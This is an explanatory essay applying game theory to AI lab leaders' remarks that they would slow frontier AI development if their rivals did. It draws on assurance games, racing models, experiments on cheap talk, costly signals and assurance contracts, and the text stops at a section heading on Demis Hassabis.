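# AI lab leaders' remarks that they would slow down if their rivals did

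## Why a lab might slow down only if its rivals did

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The four at the centre of the debate over slowing down are OpenAI, led by Sam Altman; Google DeepMind, led by Demis Hassabis; Anthropic, led by Dario Amodei; and Elon Musk's xAI. They compete for the same customers, researchers and chips, and their leaders have warned that the technology could end in catastrophe. Since January 2026, Hassabis, Amodei and Altman have each said that they would welcome or accept slower AI development if labs or countries coordinated it, and Musk also backed a slowdown in September 2026. All four made their remarks conditional on the others slowing down too.

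The condition may be an excuse, but a lab can also sincerely prefer a slower pace for everyone and still have good reason to keep going while its rivals do. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help work out when both are true.

Slowing down could mean several things. A pause is a stop to the training of more capable models for some period. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities without necessarily stopping it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed four options for a frontier lab, which *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares:

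- a temporary pause on improving frontier capabilities, during which all of the lab's computing power serves customers;
- minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research (70% and 25% in the group's example, which leaves 5% for everything else);
- a lag, of nine months in the example, on the models that a lab uses for AI research, which amounts to a limit on AI that improves AI;
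- a ceiling on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, which outside assessors would enforce.

A lab could do any of these unilaterally, or several labs could do it together in a coordinated slowdown. Some designs have rules that make a lab's slowdown depend on its rivals. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes one in which all the labs hire the same outside auditor, and each promises to pause certain work if its own model or another developer's fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities.

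### Two labs

Suppose two labs, A and B, each choose once whether to slow down or race, without knowing the other's choice. The table lists A's payoff first and B's second. The numbers are invented and represent how much a lab likes each outcome, all things considered.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both labs slow down, they stay in business and safety research has time to catch up, so each rates this outcome 4. A lab that races alone takes the market but raises the chance of a disaster that would hit it along with everyone else, so it rates this outcome 3. The lab left behind rates it 0, because it has lost its position and hardly reduced the danger. If both race, each rates the outcome 2.

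A does better by slowing if B slows (4 against 3) and by racing if B races (2 against 0). The same holds for B, so the outcomes in which both slow or both race are stable, meaning neither lab gains by switching alone. Game theorists call such outcomes Nash equilibria. A game with these two equilibria is an assurance game, or stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together but are each tempted to leave and chase a hare.

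A's best choice depends on the probability p it assigns to B slowing. Slowing gives A 4p on average, since it gets 4 if B slows and nothing otherwise. Racing gives 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Slowing is better when 4p > 2 + p, which means p must be more than 2/3. A lab that thinks its rival has a 60% chance of slowing will therefore race (2.6 against 2.4), even though it would most like both labs to slow. So outsiders can't tell from racing alone whether a lab's stated preference for slowing is sincere.

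The payoff for racing alone could be 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the lead is worth more or the lab thinks a disaster is less likely.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Racing now gives 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, so slowing is better only if p is more than 2, which is impossible for a probability. Even a lab that is certain its rival will slow does better by racing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by not cooperating whatever the other does, though both prefer 4 each to 2 each. Reassurance can reduce the advantage of racing from 2 points to 1 but can't remove it. Changing the payoffs would help. A penalty of more than 1 point for racing while the rival slows, through law or lost contracts, would turn the second table back into an assurance game.

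The shift from an assurance game to a prisoner's dilemma is more gradual than their names suggest, and an assurance game with a strong temptation to race is in practice almost as hard to escape as a prisoner's dilemma. If racing alone has a payoff of T (at least 2), slowing is worthwhile when p exceeds 2/(6 − T). The required confidence is 50% at T = 2, 67% at T = 3, 80% at T = 3.5 and 100% at T = 4.

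### Five labs, and the level of support each one needs

There are more than two frontier labs. Suppose there are five, with the payoffs of the first table. A lab that slows gets 4 if all four rivals also slow and 0 otherwise, while a lab that races gets 3 if all four rivals slow and 2 otherwise. As before, slowing has the higher expected payoff only if p is greater than 2/3, but p is now the probability that all four rivals slow. If each rival slows independently with probability q, then p is q⁴, so q must be above roughly 90%. If q is 80%, the chance that all four slow is only 41%.

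That result depends on the four deciding independently. If they would all slow or all race together, because they are responding to the same law or public event, 67% is enough again. This is one reason joint announcements matter, in addition to each lab's own willingness to slow down.

The assumption that one holdout ruins everything is also extreme. In the 1970s the economist Thomas Schelling and the sociologist Mark Granovetter studied group choices in which each person's decision depends on how many others act. Schelling wrote about ice hockey players who went without helmets, though many of them would have voted for a rule requiring everyone to wear one. He asked how large a group must be before its members gain by acting together even if outsiders don't join them. Granovetter gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person joins in. In his best-known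 example, a hundred people stand in a square with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts a riot, the person with threshold 1 follows, and eventually all hundred are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only one person would riot, even though the crowd is almost identical.

Each lab has to decide whether to slow down before it can be sure what the others will do. Its participation threshold is the number of other labs it must expect to slow down before it will do so too. Suppose five labs have thresholds of 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4. None will slow down alone, so if each expects no other lab to move, none does. But if the two most willing labs each expect the other to slow down, both do. The third lab then has the two partners it needs, and the fourth and fifth follow in turn. Only the labs' expectations differ between the two cases,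 not their preferences. Expected support can therefore decide whether a coalition for a pause forms, so it matters how statements can change expectations.

The damage a holdout does depends on which lab it is. If the lab with threshold 4 races regardless, the other four can still hold together, because each has three partners and none needs more. If one of the two most willing labs races regardless, the remaining thresholds are 1, 2, 3 and 4, but each lab has at most three partners. The lab that needs four drops out, followed by the labs that need three, two and one, as each is left with too few partners.

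### Which game the labs are in

The payoffs used so far are invented, and the one that determines which game the labs are playing is the payoff for racing when everyone else has stopped. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, derives that payoff from beliefs about disaster. Two players can build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, or refrain. If neither builds, both get 0. A lone builder loses control of its AI with probability d, in which case everyone loses D, and otherwise wins W. Racing against a rival that has stopped is therefore worth (1 − d)W − dD, which is negative when d is greater than W/(W + D), so refraining is then better. The race is a prisoner's dilemma below that threshold and an assurance game above it. The threshold is a 10% risk if disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good, 1% if it is 99 times as bad, and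 50% if the two are equal.

That formula leaves out how bad it would be to lose to a rival, which is the reason people usually give when they say that nobody can risk stopping. Losing matters only if the rival races, and in that case racing is the better reply in both games. Fear of losing therefore can't create a prisoner's dilemma here, but it can make it much harder for labs in an assurance game to slow down together, because each must be more confident that the other will slow. Suppose the risk of disaster is 20%, disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and two racing labs are equally likely to win. If losing is as bad as winning is good, slowing is the better choice once the rival is 44% likely to slow. If losing is five times as bad as that, the threshold rises to 71%.

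Some of the leaders' stated beliefs put them in or near the assurance game. Amodei and Musk have both put the probability of AI catastrophe at 10% or more, according to the essay, while Altman has called the risk "not zero" and Hassabis has called it probably non-negligible. Whether they consider disaster 9 times as bad as winning is good is unknown. A reader of the essay objected that an individual in charge might see early superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever. W would then be very large for the people who decide.

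Studies of races between countries divide the same way. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), of the think tank RAND, model two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects risk. When the advantage of being first is larger than the perceived risk, both are likely to accelerate. When the risk is larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable, so the report's title describes only part of its result. They also assume that exactly one country will develop the technology, which rules out a world where nobody builds it. Another RAND study, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), adds cumulative existential risk to a series of such games and finds that it could create conditions for cooperation. Katzke and Futerman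 (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, go further and call the race a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game. They argue that a state that puts survival first should not want to win a race that makes great-power war and loss of control more likely. Much of the disagreement over what to call the race comes from disagreement about how likely disaster is and how bad it would be.

### A race that unfolds over time

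The tables allow each lab only one choice, but real labs choose again every week and can respond to what a rival does. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would keep to a safe pace under those conditions without a government forcing them to.

Each firm picks a development speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing at full speed). Its capability is the sum of its past speeds, and the frontier is the leading firm's capability. A safety threshold, which represents alignment research (work on making AI do what its developers intend) or the preparedness of institutions, moves forward at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. In the model, steady pacing means developing at speed g, which keeps a firm level with the threshold, while firms that race advance faster than it does.

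There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster occurs at a rate called the hazard, which can rise as the frontier moves further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A pause doesn't remove the danger immediately, because existing models remain dangerous until safety catches up. Before any disaster, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's.

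Fudenberg and Koh then boil the hazard down to one number, the effective hazard. It is the constant disaster rate that would make racing from the safety threshold worth exactly what it is worth under the actual hazard. Two cutoffs divide the possibilities into three regions:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), only racing is an equilibrium. Two racing firms gain 1 − g more capability per unit of time than two pacing firms, and each extra unit raises both profits at rate α − β. If the hazard is smaller than this gain, both firms prefer mutual racing to mutual pacing, so neither is looking for reassurance.
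- Between that cutoff and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria. The firms would rather pace together, but against a rival that races regardless, a firm that slows gives up growth worth α per unit of capability and gets too little safety in exchange.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not. The hazard is so high that a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never will.

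With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in the middle region, with an effective hazard of 0.9. Each firm gets 0.40 per unit of its starting profit if both pace from the threshold, and 0.345 if both race. A firm with a small lead over a rival that always races gets 0.340 if it slows until the rival catches up and then resumes racing, and 0.345 if it never slows. The game is the same as in the first payoff table, with time and a hazard added.

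None of the three regions is a prisoner's dilemma, at least for firms that start level at the safety threshold, because each firm sees the other's capability immediately. If one firm breaks away from joint pacing, its rival races too, so the first firm ends up with about what mutual racing would have given it. The dilemma returns if firms can't see each other's progress right away. Labs develop models internally well before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between building a capability and deploying it, during which the rival can't see it. A firm can then race in secret for the length of the lag and build a lasting lead of 1 − g times that length. With a six-month lag and g = 1/2, the lead is three months of full-speed development.

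Under their formulas, with the same profit figures and a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold, secret racing against a pacing rival is worth 0.345 when the lag is close to zero. Its value passes the 0.40 from joint pacing once the lag is long enough, and approaches 0.417 for very long lags. At that point the payoffs have the same order as in the second table, with cheating first, cooperating second and mutual racing third. Pacing can be sustained at any lag only when the effective hazard is above the upper cutoff. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for instance through outside evaluators such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

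Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper *Racing to Ruin* (July 2026) models firms that cannot resume racing once they stop and that learn of a rival's stop through imperfect monitoring. When monitoring is very noisy, racing until disaster can be self-enforcing. When it is precise enough, the firms always stop eventually, but each would prefer to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped. A leader who offers to slow down if the others do expresses a similar preference. The model also shows how two firms that both make this offer sincerely can waste time waiting for each other.

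These models leave out a good deal. They include only two firms, which are equally good at development and agree about the hazard. Safety advances at its own speed, so a lab that slows can't move its freed computing power into safety research. The firms care only about profits, though according to the paper, pacing would be easier if they also cared about wider losses. Where both outcomes are possible, the models don't determine which one occurs.

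*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs and reaches a bleaker conclusion. Each lab sets a single share of its computing power to devote to capability research throughout a dangerous period, which begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses top human experts. Each lab counts only a third of the danger its speed adds, and competes for a commercial prize that favours early arrival. In Gan's baseline, the racing labs put half their computing power into research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all moved at the common pace that maximises their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe. But each lab would gain by speeding up from that pace, so a voluntary pledge to keep to it would not hold.

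If one lab slowed alone to the common pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%, because its rivals would slow down a little too. That 18-point drop is only 27% of what a rule binding all three labs would achieve, but it would not be futile. Gan took the 75% starting figure from an AI Futures Project scenario rather than estimating it.

Labs in Fudenberg and Koh's model can change course when a rival cheats, but labs in Gan's can't. I think this explains most of the difference between the two results, so verification, the means of checking that another party has in fact slowed, seems decisive. Labs that can see each other's progress and respond quickly are plausibly in an assurance game if the danger is high enough, while labs that can't are closer to a prisoner's dilemma, whatever their leaders would prefer. A pause may also get harder to police the longer it lasts. *Agreements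 Have a Clock* (2026), which models a pause between the United States and China, points out that computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret effort needs less and less time to advance.

### An experiment with people

Firms in these models calculate perfectly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 completed the experiment, and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and a tie split the prize. A winner or tied player then risked a setback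 that wiped out all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

Suppose that each player must play either Safe in every round or Unsafe in every round. If m is the maximum risk, a player's average payoff in points over the expected nine rounds is as follows.

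| | Rival always Safe | Rival always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always Unsafe | 121.6 × (1 − m) | 68 × (1 − m) |

Both players being Safe is stable when 59 is at least 121.6 × (1 − m), where m is the maximum risk, so m must be about 0.515 or more. Both being Unsafe is stable when 68 × (1 − m) is at least 5.4, so m must be about 0.921 or less. Between those values both outcomes are stable, and the players are in an assurance game. At a maximum risk of 60%, a player should be Safe only if the rival is at least 68% likely to be Safe, almost the same threshold as in the first table. At a maximum risk of 90%, the threshold falls to 3%.

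The participants did not behave as if they had worked this out. From the second round on, they chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both 60% and 90% maximum risk, and 64% of the time at 10%. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions in advance: that the 90% group would play more safely than the 60% group, and that people's general taste for risk would predict their choices. Both predictions failed. The rival's previous move did predict participants' choices. In a model that also accounted for race position, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had done so.

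The evidence for the result in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, those further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but the effect only just reached statistical significance in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and missed it in another (p = 0.113). The pattern weakened or reversed after a player's own Unsafe choice. These results come from exploratory analyses, and the paper warns against reading them as cause and effect. The finding that players matched a rival's recklessness is better supported and more relevant to conditional restraint.

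The range from 0.515 to 0.921 depends on limiting players to two fixed strategies. Fernández Domingos and Han also consider players who start with either move and then copy the rival. With these strategies included, always playing Safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels they tested, because a rival can play Unsafe once, go half a step ahead and win at almost no risk. At 90% risk, the only equilibrium is to start Safe and then copy. This result supports conditional cooperation, but it holds partly because only winners face the setback. A player who stays half a step behind an Unsafe rival is therefore out of danger, whereas an AI disaster would also harm the runner-up. The experiment also had only two players, small stakes and no way to make an agreement.

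### States choosing a moratorium

A lab's rivals include foreign labs, so its leaders' conditions for slowing down often involve governments as well as companies. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that each choose between racing to superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racer wins, and a moratorium with maximum safety. The choice depends on how far ahead one state is, how much winning matters, how uncertain the technology is, and above all how bad losing control would be compared with how good a safe win would be. Four situations can result: both states race; both pause whatever the other does; only the leader pauses, while the laggard tries to overtake; or each pauses if it trusts the other to, which the paper calls the world of trust.

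The paper's formulas can be applied to two equally advanced states in a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty. Each state would pause only if it trusted the other to do the same, provided the harm from a disaster is between about 1.6 and 8.9 times the value of a safe win. Below that range both would race, and above it each would pause even if the other raced. A smaller prize for winning lowers both limits.

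Roussel and colleagues infer from expert statements and opinion polls that the perceived cost is rising, though their evidence comes mainly from Western countries. In their game, the two states also play only once and put the same cost on catastrophe. A moratorium in the model removes the risk and slows a state down, but that state can still win. A real ban on building superintelligence would leave no prize for careful development, so the thresholds for that policy could be quite different.

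## What a statement can change, and when it should be believed

In an assurance game, a lab's best choice depends on how likely it thinks its rivals are to slow down. A rival's statement can change that estimate even if it is what economists call cheap talk. *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) defines this as costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable communication. An interview answer from the head of an AI company nearly fits that definition. It isn't entirely costless, because employees, journalists and lawmakers can quote it back later, but the company can keep training models without breaking any promise.

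### Two tests of a message

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) argues that talk can be useful even though anyone can lie, but that it does not reliably lead people to the best available outcome. Talk affects payoffs only if listeners act on it, and a speaker who shares the listener's interests has no reason to mislead. It can always be rational to ignore talk altogether, because speakers who expect to be ignored may as well say anything, which gives listeners no reason to listen. Farrell and Rabin doubt that people behave this way. They think listeners start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

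Two tests help a listener decide whether to believe a statement. A message is self-committing if the speaker, once believed, would want to do what they said. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. Suppose Susan and Roberto want to have dinner together, and Susan tells him which restaurant she is going to. Her message passes both tests. If Roberto believes her, he will go there, so she will want to go there too, and she has nothing to gain by naming a different place.

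Suppose lab A tells lab B that it will slow down. In the earlier assurance game, A's message is self-committing, because if B believes it and slows down, A gets 4 by keeping its word and 3 by breaking it. In the prisoner's dilemma, A would do better to break its word, because it would get 5 by racing alone.

The message is not self-signalling in either game. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that in some stag hunts each player wants the other to cooperate, whatever that player intends to do. In the stag hunt here, a lab that intends to race gets 3 if its rival slows down and 2 if its rival races, so it too would say "I would slow down". In the prisoner's dilemma it has more to gain, because it gets 5 instead of 2 if its rival slows down. Aumann concluded that an agreement to cooperate conveys no information about what the players will do. Farrell and Rabin acknowledged that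 the argument had force but suspected that talk would still help.

One of Farrell and Rabin's examples is close to the AI case. Two firms dominate a market, and one tells the other, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." If each firm cares enough about future profits and would return to full production if the other cheated, the proposal is self-committing. But a firm that planned to cheat would also want its rival to cut output, so the proposal isn't self-signalling. Competition law still discourages rivals from talking to each other about prices, and Farrell and Rabin think the evidence generally supports the law, because such talk may work.

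Talk is less effective when players agree that they should cooperate but disagree about how. Farrell showed that even a small conflict of this kind keeps cheap talk from coordinating players completely. Labs could have this conflict if they all wanted a slowdown, but the leader wanted to freeze everyone's current position and the others wanted time to catch up first.

### Experiments on talk

Economists have tested Aumann's objection by paying people to play these games. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in coordination games*, studied a stag hunt in which the safe choice paid 800 points whatever the other player did, and the cooperative choice paid 1,000 if both players made it and nothing otherwise. Aumann's objection doesn't apply in this game, because someone who intends to play safe gains nothing by misleading the other player.

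Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, ran the same game with students in Manchester, alongside a version in which the safe choice paid 900 if the other player cooperated and 700 if not. In that version, even a player who intends to play safe wants the other to cooperate, just as a racing lab wants its rival to slow down. The 160 students played ten rounds each, with a new opponent each time. In half the sessions, both players first announced by computer what they intended to choose.

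Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested one-way messages in an experiment in Barcelona. In each round, one member of each pair marked an intended choice on a slip of paper, and the other read it before choosing. One of the games paid 90, 80, 70 and 50 pesetas. Subtracting 50 and dividing by 10 gives 4, 3, 2 and 0, the two labs' payoffs in the assurance game. The table shows the share of pairs in which both players cooperated. The figures for Cooper and colleagues come from Charness's paper and cover the last 11 of 22 rounds.

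| | Does Aumann's objection apply? | No messages | One-way messages | Two-way messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | No | 0% | 53% | 90% |
| Clark and colleagues, same payoffs | No | 2% | – | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues, altered payoffs | Yes | 5.5% | – | 18.5% |
| Charness, payoffs equivalent to 4, 3, 2, 0 | Yes | 21% | 84% | – |
| Charness, prisoner's dilemma | Yes | – | 2% | – |

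The Manchester results support Aumann. Students announced cooperation about equally often in both versions, but when both players had announced it, both cooperated in 137 of 148 cases in the original game and only 32 of 130 in the altered one. The Barcelona results count against him. Of the 112 senders who announced cooperation in the game with the labs' payoffs, 100 were in pairs where both players cooperated. Promise-keeping alone doesn't explain this, because in the prisoner's dilemma 71 of 90 senders announced cooperation and only 7 of those 71 cooperated. Few of their partners believed them, and only 6 of the partners cooperated.

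It is unclear why the two experiments differ. Cooperating required slightly more confidence in the other player in the altered Manchester game than in the original (87.5% against 80%), but messages worked about as well in Barcelona when Charness raised the required confidence from 67% to 87.5%. Charness also ran the altered Manchester payoffs with one-way written messages, and both players cooperated 84% of the time. The remaining possible explanations are the use of paper or computers, whether one player or both sent messages, and differences between the students. The experiments therefore support anything from a modest effect of talk to a very large one in a situation with the labs' incentives.

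Whether people speak before or after deciding what to do also matters. Joseph Farrell suggested in 1988 that Aumann's objection is compelling if people decide before they speak, but much less clear if they speak first. Charness tested this by making senders fix their choice before they wrote their message, in a version of the game where cooperating alone paid 10 pesetas. Both players cooperated 38% of the time, compared with 88% when the message came first and 13% with no messages. Results varied so much between groups that the difference between choosing first and having no messages wasn't significant on the most cautious statistical test. A lab leader who has already ordered next year's chips and scheduled the next training run is more like the senders who chose first.

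A slowdown would also need more than two participants. In *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, Blume and Ortmann (2007) put people in groups of nine and had them choose an effort level from 1 to 7 in each of eight rounds. In one game, everyone's earnings depended on the lowest level anyone chose, so one person could lower them for the whole group. Without messages, about 80% of players chose the highest level in the first round, but in three of the four groups one person chose the lowest level, and cooperation soon collapsed. None of the four groups ended with a majority at the highest level. When all nine players could announce their intentions before each round, six of eight groups ended with such a majority, and in one of those six everybody chose the highest level in every round.

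In the two groups where talk failed, many players announced the highest level and then chose a lower one, and one group fell to the lowest level. Messages made no clear difference in the first round of this game, so the benefit came from repeated play, which let players see whether announcements matched results. A majority is also a lenient standard of success if one holdout can ruin a slowdown.

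Everyone in these experiments could see the payoff table, a large advantage over the labs. A participant who read "I intend to cooperate" in the Barcelona stag hunt knew that the sender would gain by keeping the promise. A lab that hears the same thing from a rival has to guess whether the rival would rather slow together than race alone. The rival's leader offers the statement as evidence of that preference, but a lab that would rather race alone has the stronger motive to make it. A leader's remark by itself can therefore probably do less than the better results from Barcelona suggest.

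### The two halves of the usual remark

AI leaders who say they would slow down usually add that others would not. Such a statement can raise a listener's confidence in the speaker and lower it in everyone else.

Suppose a lab faces four rivals and will slow down only if it is more than two-thirds sure that all four will. If it gives each rival an independent 90% chance of slowing, the chance that all four slow is 0.9⁴, or 0.656, which is just too low. If one rival's leader then expresses willingness and the lab becomes certain of that rival, the chance rises to 0.9³, or 0.729, and the lab slows. But if the leader also expresses doubts about the other three, and the lab lowers its estimate for each of them to 85%, the chance is 0.85³, or 0.614, which is lower than before the leader spoke. The lab slows only if its estimate for each of the three stays above 87.4%, so a drop of less than three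 points in those estimates is enough to stop it from slowing, even though it is certain of the speaker.

How far the estimate should fall depends on what the speaker knows. A leader who has privately approached the other labs and reports that they refused gives the listener much more information than one who repeats a common suspicion, although repeating it may help make everyone expect a race. Clark and colleagues ran a third game in which players had every incentive to announce their intentions truthfully. Honest messages helped players coordinate, but often on the worse outcome. About half of the announcements were for the safe choice, and when both players announced it, they followed through 21 times out of 22.

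A leader who would slow down if rivals did, but expects them not to, will race. A rival who believes both parts of the remark therefore learns that the speaker might join a coordinated slowdown, but has no reason to expect the speaker to slow down next month. The jump from 90% to certainty in the example assumes that the listener expects the speaker's condition to be met.

The remark would be more useful if it specified how many rivals would have to slow down. In the earlier example of five labs, the two most willing labs could set off the whole sequence if they both said "we would slow down if one other leading lab did." A lab that would slow down only if all the others did couldn't start the sequence, though it could complete it.

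A remark from one rival may also not be enough. If the listening lab starts out thinking each of its four rivals is 80% likely to slow down, the chance that all four will is 41%. Becoming certain of one rival raises that chance to 51%, and becoming certain of two raises it to 64%. It passes two-thirds only when the lab is certain of three rivals, which raises it to 80%.

### Statements that cost something

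A speaker can be more convincing by sending a costly signal, an act or statement whose costs would deter someone who didn't mean it. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways for the leaders of states to do this. They can sink costs by incurring them up front, for instance by mobilising troops, or tie their hands by creating a penalty that they will face only if they fail to follow through, such as anger among their own voters. In the equilibria of Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, though this also creates a greater risk of war.

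The labs' payoffs suggest why tied hands might suit them too. Suppose A wants to prove that it prefers slowing together to racing alone. If its signal persuades B to slow, a sincere lab gains 2 points, because it gets 4 instead of 2. A pretender with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs gains 3, because it gets 5 instead of 2. The pretender would therefore give up more to send the signal, so A can't prove its sincerity by burning money. A penalty that applies only if A races after B has slowed works better. A sincere lab loses nothing by accepting it, and if the penalty is more than 1 point, even the pretender does better by keeping its word.

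*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two types. Installment costs fall due in the future whatever the other side does, such as several years of fees for outside inspectors. Reducible costs are paid up front, but the signaller can recover them by keeping its word. A lab could, for example, pay a deposit that it gets back when it slows down. Quek tested all four types in experiments. Sunk costs, tied hands and installment costs made a signal more credible only when the costs were high, while reducible costs helped even when they were low. If this carries over to AI companies, most small gestures will earn them little trust.

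Much of the work on costly signals concerns threats, but the political scientist Andrew Kydd has applied the idea to reassurance, where a state wants to convince a rival that it prefers cooperation. In Kydd's account, the state makes a gesture too risky for a state that plans to exploit its rival, but small enough for a trustworthy state to survive if the rival doesn't respond. One of his main cases is the end of the Cold War, when Mikhail Gorbachev announced in December 1988 that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops without waiting for NATO to do the same.

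A lab could make a similar gesture by slowing for a limited period and inviting its rivals to follow. This is better evidence than burning money, because a lab that hoped to exploit its rivals would also give up the chance to race ahead if they slowed during that period.

### Promises that take effect only if others join

An assurance contract binds those who sign only once enough others have signed, so a lab can commit to slowing down without the risk of going first. Crowdfunding works this way when sites charge backers only if a project reaches its target. Suppose A and B can sign an enforceable contract to slow down, which takes effect only if both sign. Otherwise, both will race. If A signs, it gets 4 if B signs and 2 if B doesn't. If A refuses, it gets 2 either way. Signing can't leave A worse off, however little it trusts B, so the two-thirds threshold no longer applies. The same reasoning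 holds for the prisoner's dilemma.

All of this depends on enforcement. The Free State Project, a libertarian campaign, asked people to promise to move to New Hampshire within five years of the 20,000th promise. It reached that number in 2016, but by 2022 only about 6,000 participants had moved. Partial commitment may still be better than talk. In *A Road to Efficiency through Communication and Commitment*, Avoyan and Ramos (2023) found that players of a game like Blume and Ortmann's who could commit to their announcements a little at a time earned more than players whose messages were nonbinding.

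Treaties have minimum participation clauses for the same purpose. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed 55 countries to ratify it, including industrialised countries that produced 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. It came into force in 2005 without the United States, after Russia ratified. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, requires all 44 countries on a named list to ratify it and has never come into force. A low threshold lets willing countries start but leaves them exposed to holdouts. Requiring every country to ratify lets any one of them block the treaty.

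*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes an assurance contract for the labs' employees. Each signer would promise to stop work on AI capabilities for at least K months if at least N employees of every frontier lab signed too. The proposal doesn't set K or N. It lists seven labs, including Alibaba and DeepSeek in China, so too few signatures at any one of them would block the plan. The organisers would keep names secret until enough people had signed, but would publish running totals for each lab without naming the lab. They would still need a way to confirm where signers work without alerting their employers.

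The European Union made a real conditional offer before the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference. In March 2007 its leaders committed the EU to cut greenhouse gas emissions to 20% below their 1990 level by 2020, whatever other countries did. They offered to raise the cut to 30% if other developed countries committed to comparable reductions and the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately. The offer didn't specify what the United States or Japan would have to do for their cuts to count as comparable, so in practice the EU decided whether its own condition had been met.

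Copenhagen produced voluntary pledges instead of a binding treaty. The United States offered to cut emissions to about 17% below their 2005 level, which was only around 4% below 1990. In 2010 the EU repeated its offer of a 30% cut but never adopted that target, even though the European Commission estimated that year that the recession had made it considerably cheaper. EU emissions in 2020 were about 31% below the 1990 level, partly because of the pandemic. So the EU made roughly the cut it had held back to bargain with, and got nothing in return.

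The offer was probably too small to influence other countries' policies, since the extra ten points amounted to about 1% of world emissions. A leading lab's restraint would matter much more to its rivals. But a lab that promised to match "comparable" efforts would be just as free to decide that nobody had made any.

### A scale for what the leaders say

Statements about slowing down differ in how much the speaker puts at stake. The table ranks them in four steps, from weakest to strongest, using invented quotations.

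| Step | Example | What the speaker risks |
|---|---|---|
| Preference remark | "A slower pace would be better." | Almost nothing, since any conduct is compatible with it |
| Conditional willingness | "We would slow down if the others did." | Embarrassment, if the others clearly slow and the speaker doesn't |
| Conditional commitment | "We will stop training larger models within 30 days of these three labs doing so, as confirmed by this auditor." | A broken promise that outsiders can prove, and perhaps a penalty |
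| Unilateral step | A lab delays a model without waiting for its rivals. | Sales, time and position, from the start |

A conditional commitment differs from conditional willingness in that the speaker promises to act on a condition that an outsider could check. By that standard, the EU's 30% offer was only conditional willingness, despite its formality, while its 20% target was a unilateral step. The scale doesn't measure sincerity or influence. A lab might delay a model for commercial reasons and call it restraint, and several leaders expressing willingness on the same day may change expectations more than one lab's carefully drafted commitment.

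"Conditional" here means dependent on what rivals do. The word was used differently in a 2023 debate among people working on AI safety, where a "conditional pause" meant a rule requiring a developer to stop once tests showed that its AI was too dangerous, for example because it could do most of what it would need to copy itself and survive without human help. The developer could continue after showing that it had dealt with the risk. Supporters contrasted this with an immediate halt for every model above a certain size. A conditional pause of this kind would require a lab with a dangerous model to stop even if its rivals carried on, whereas a lab whose only condition is that its rivals slow down too could keep working on the same model until they did.

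## Demis Hassabis: from declining a pause letter to "I think so"

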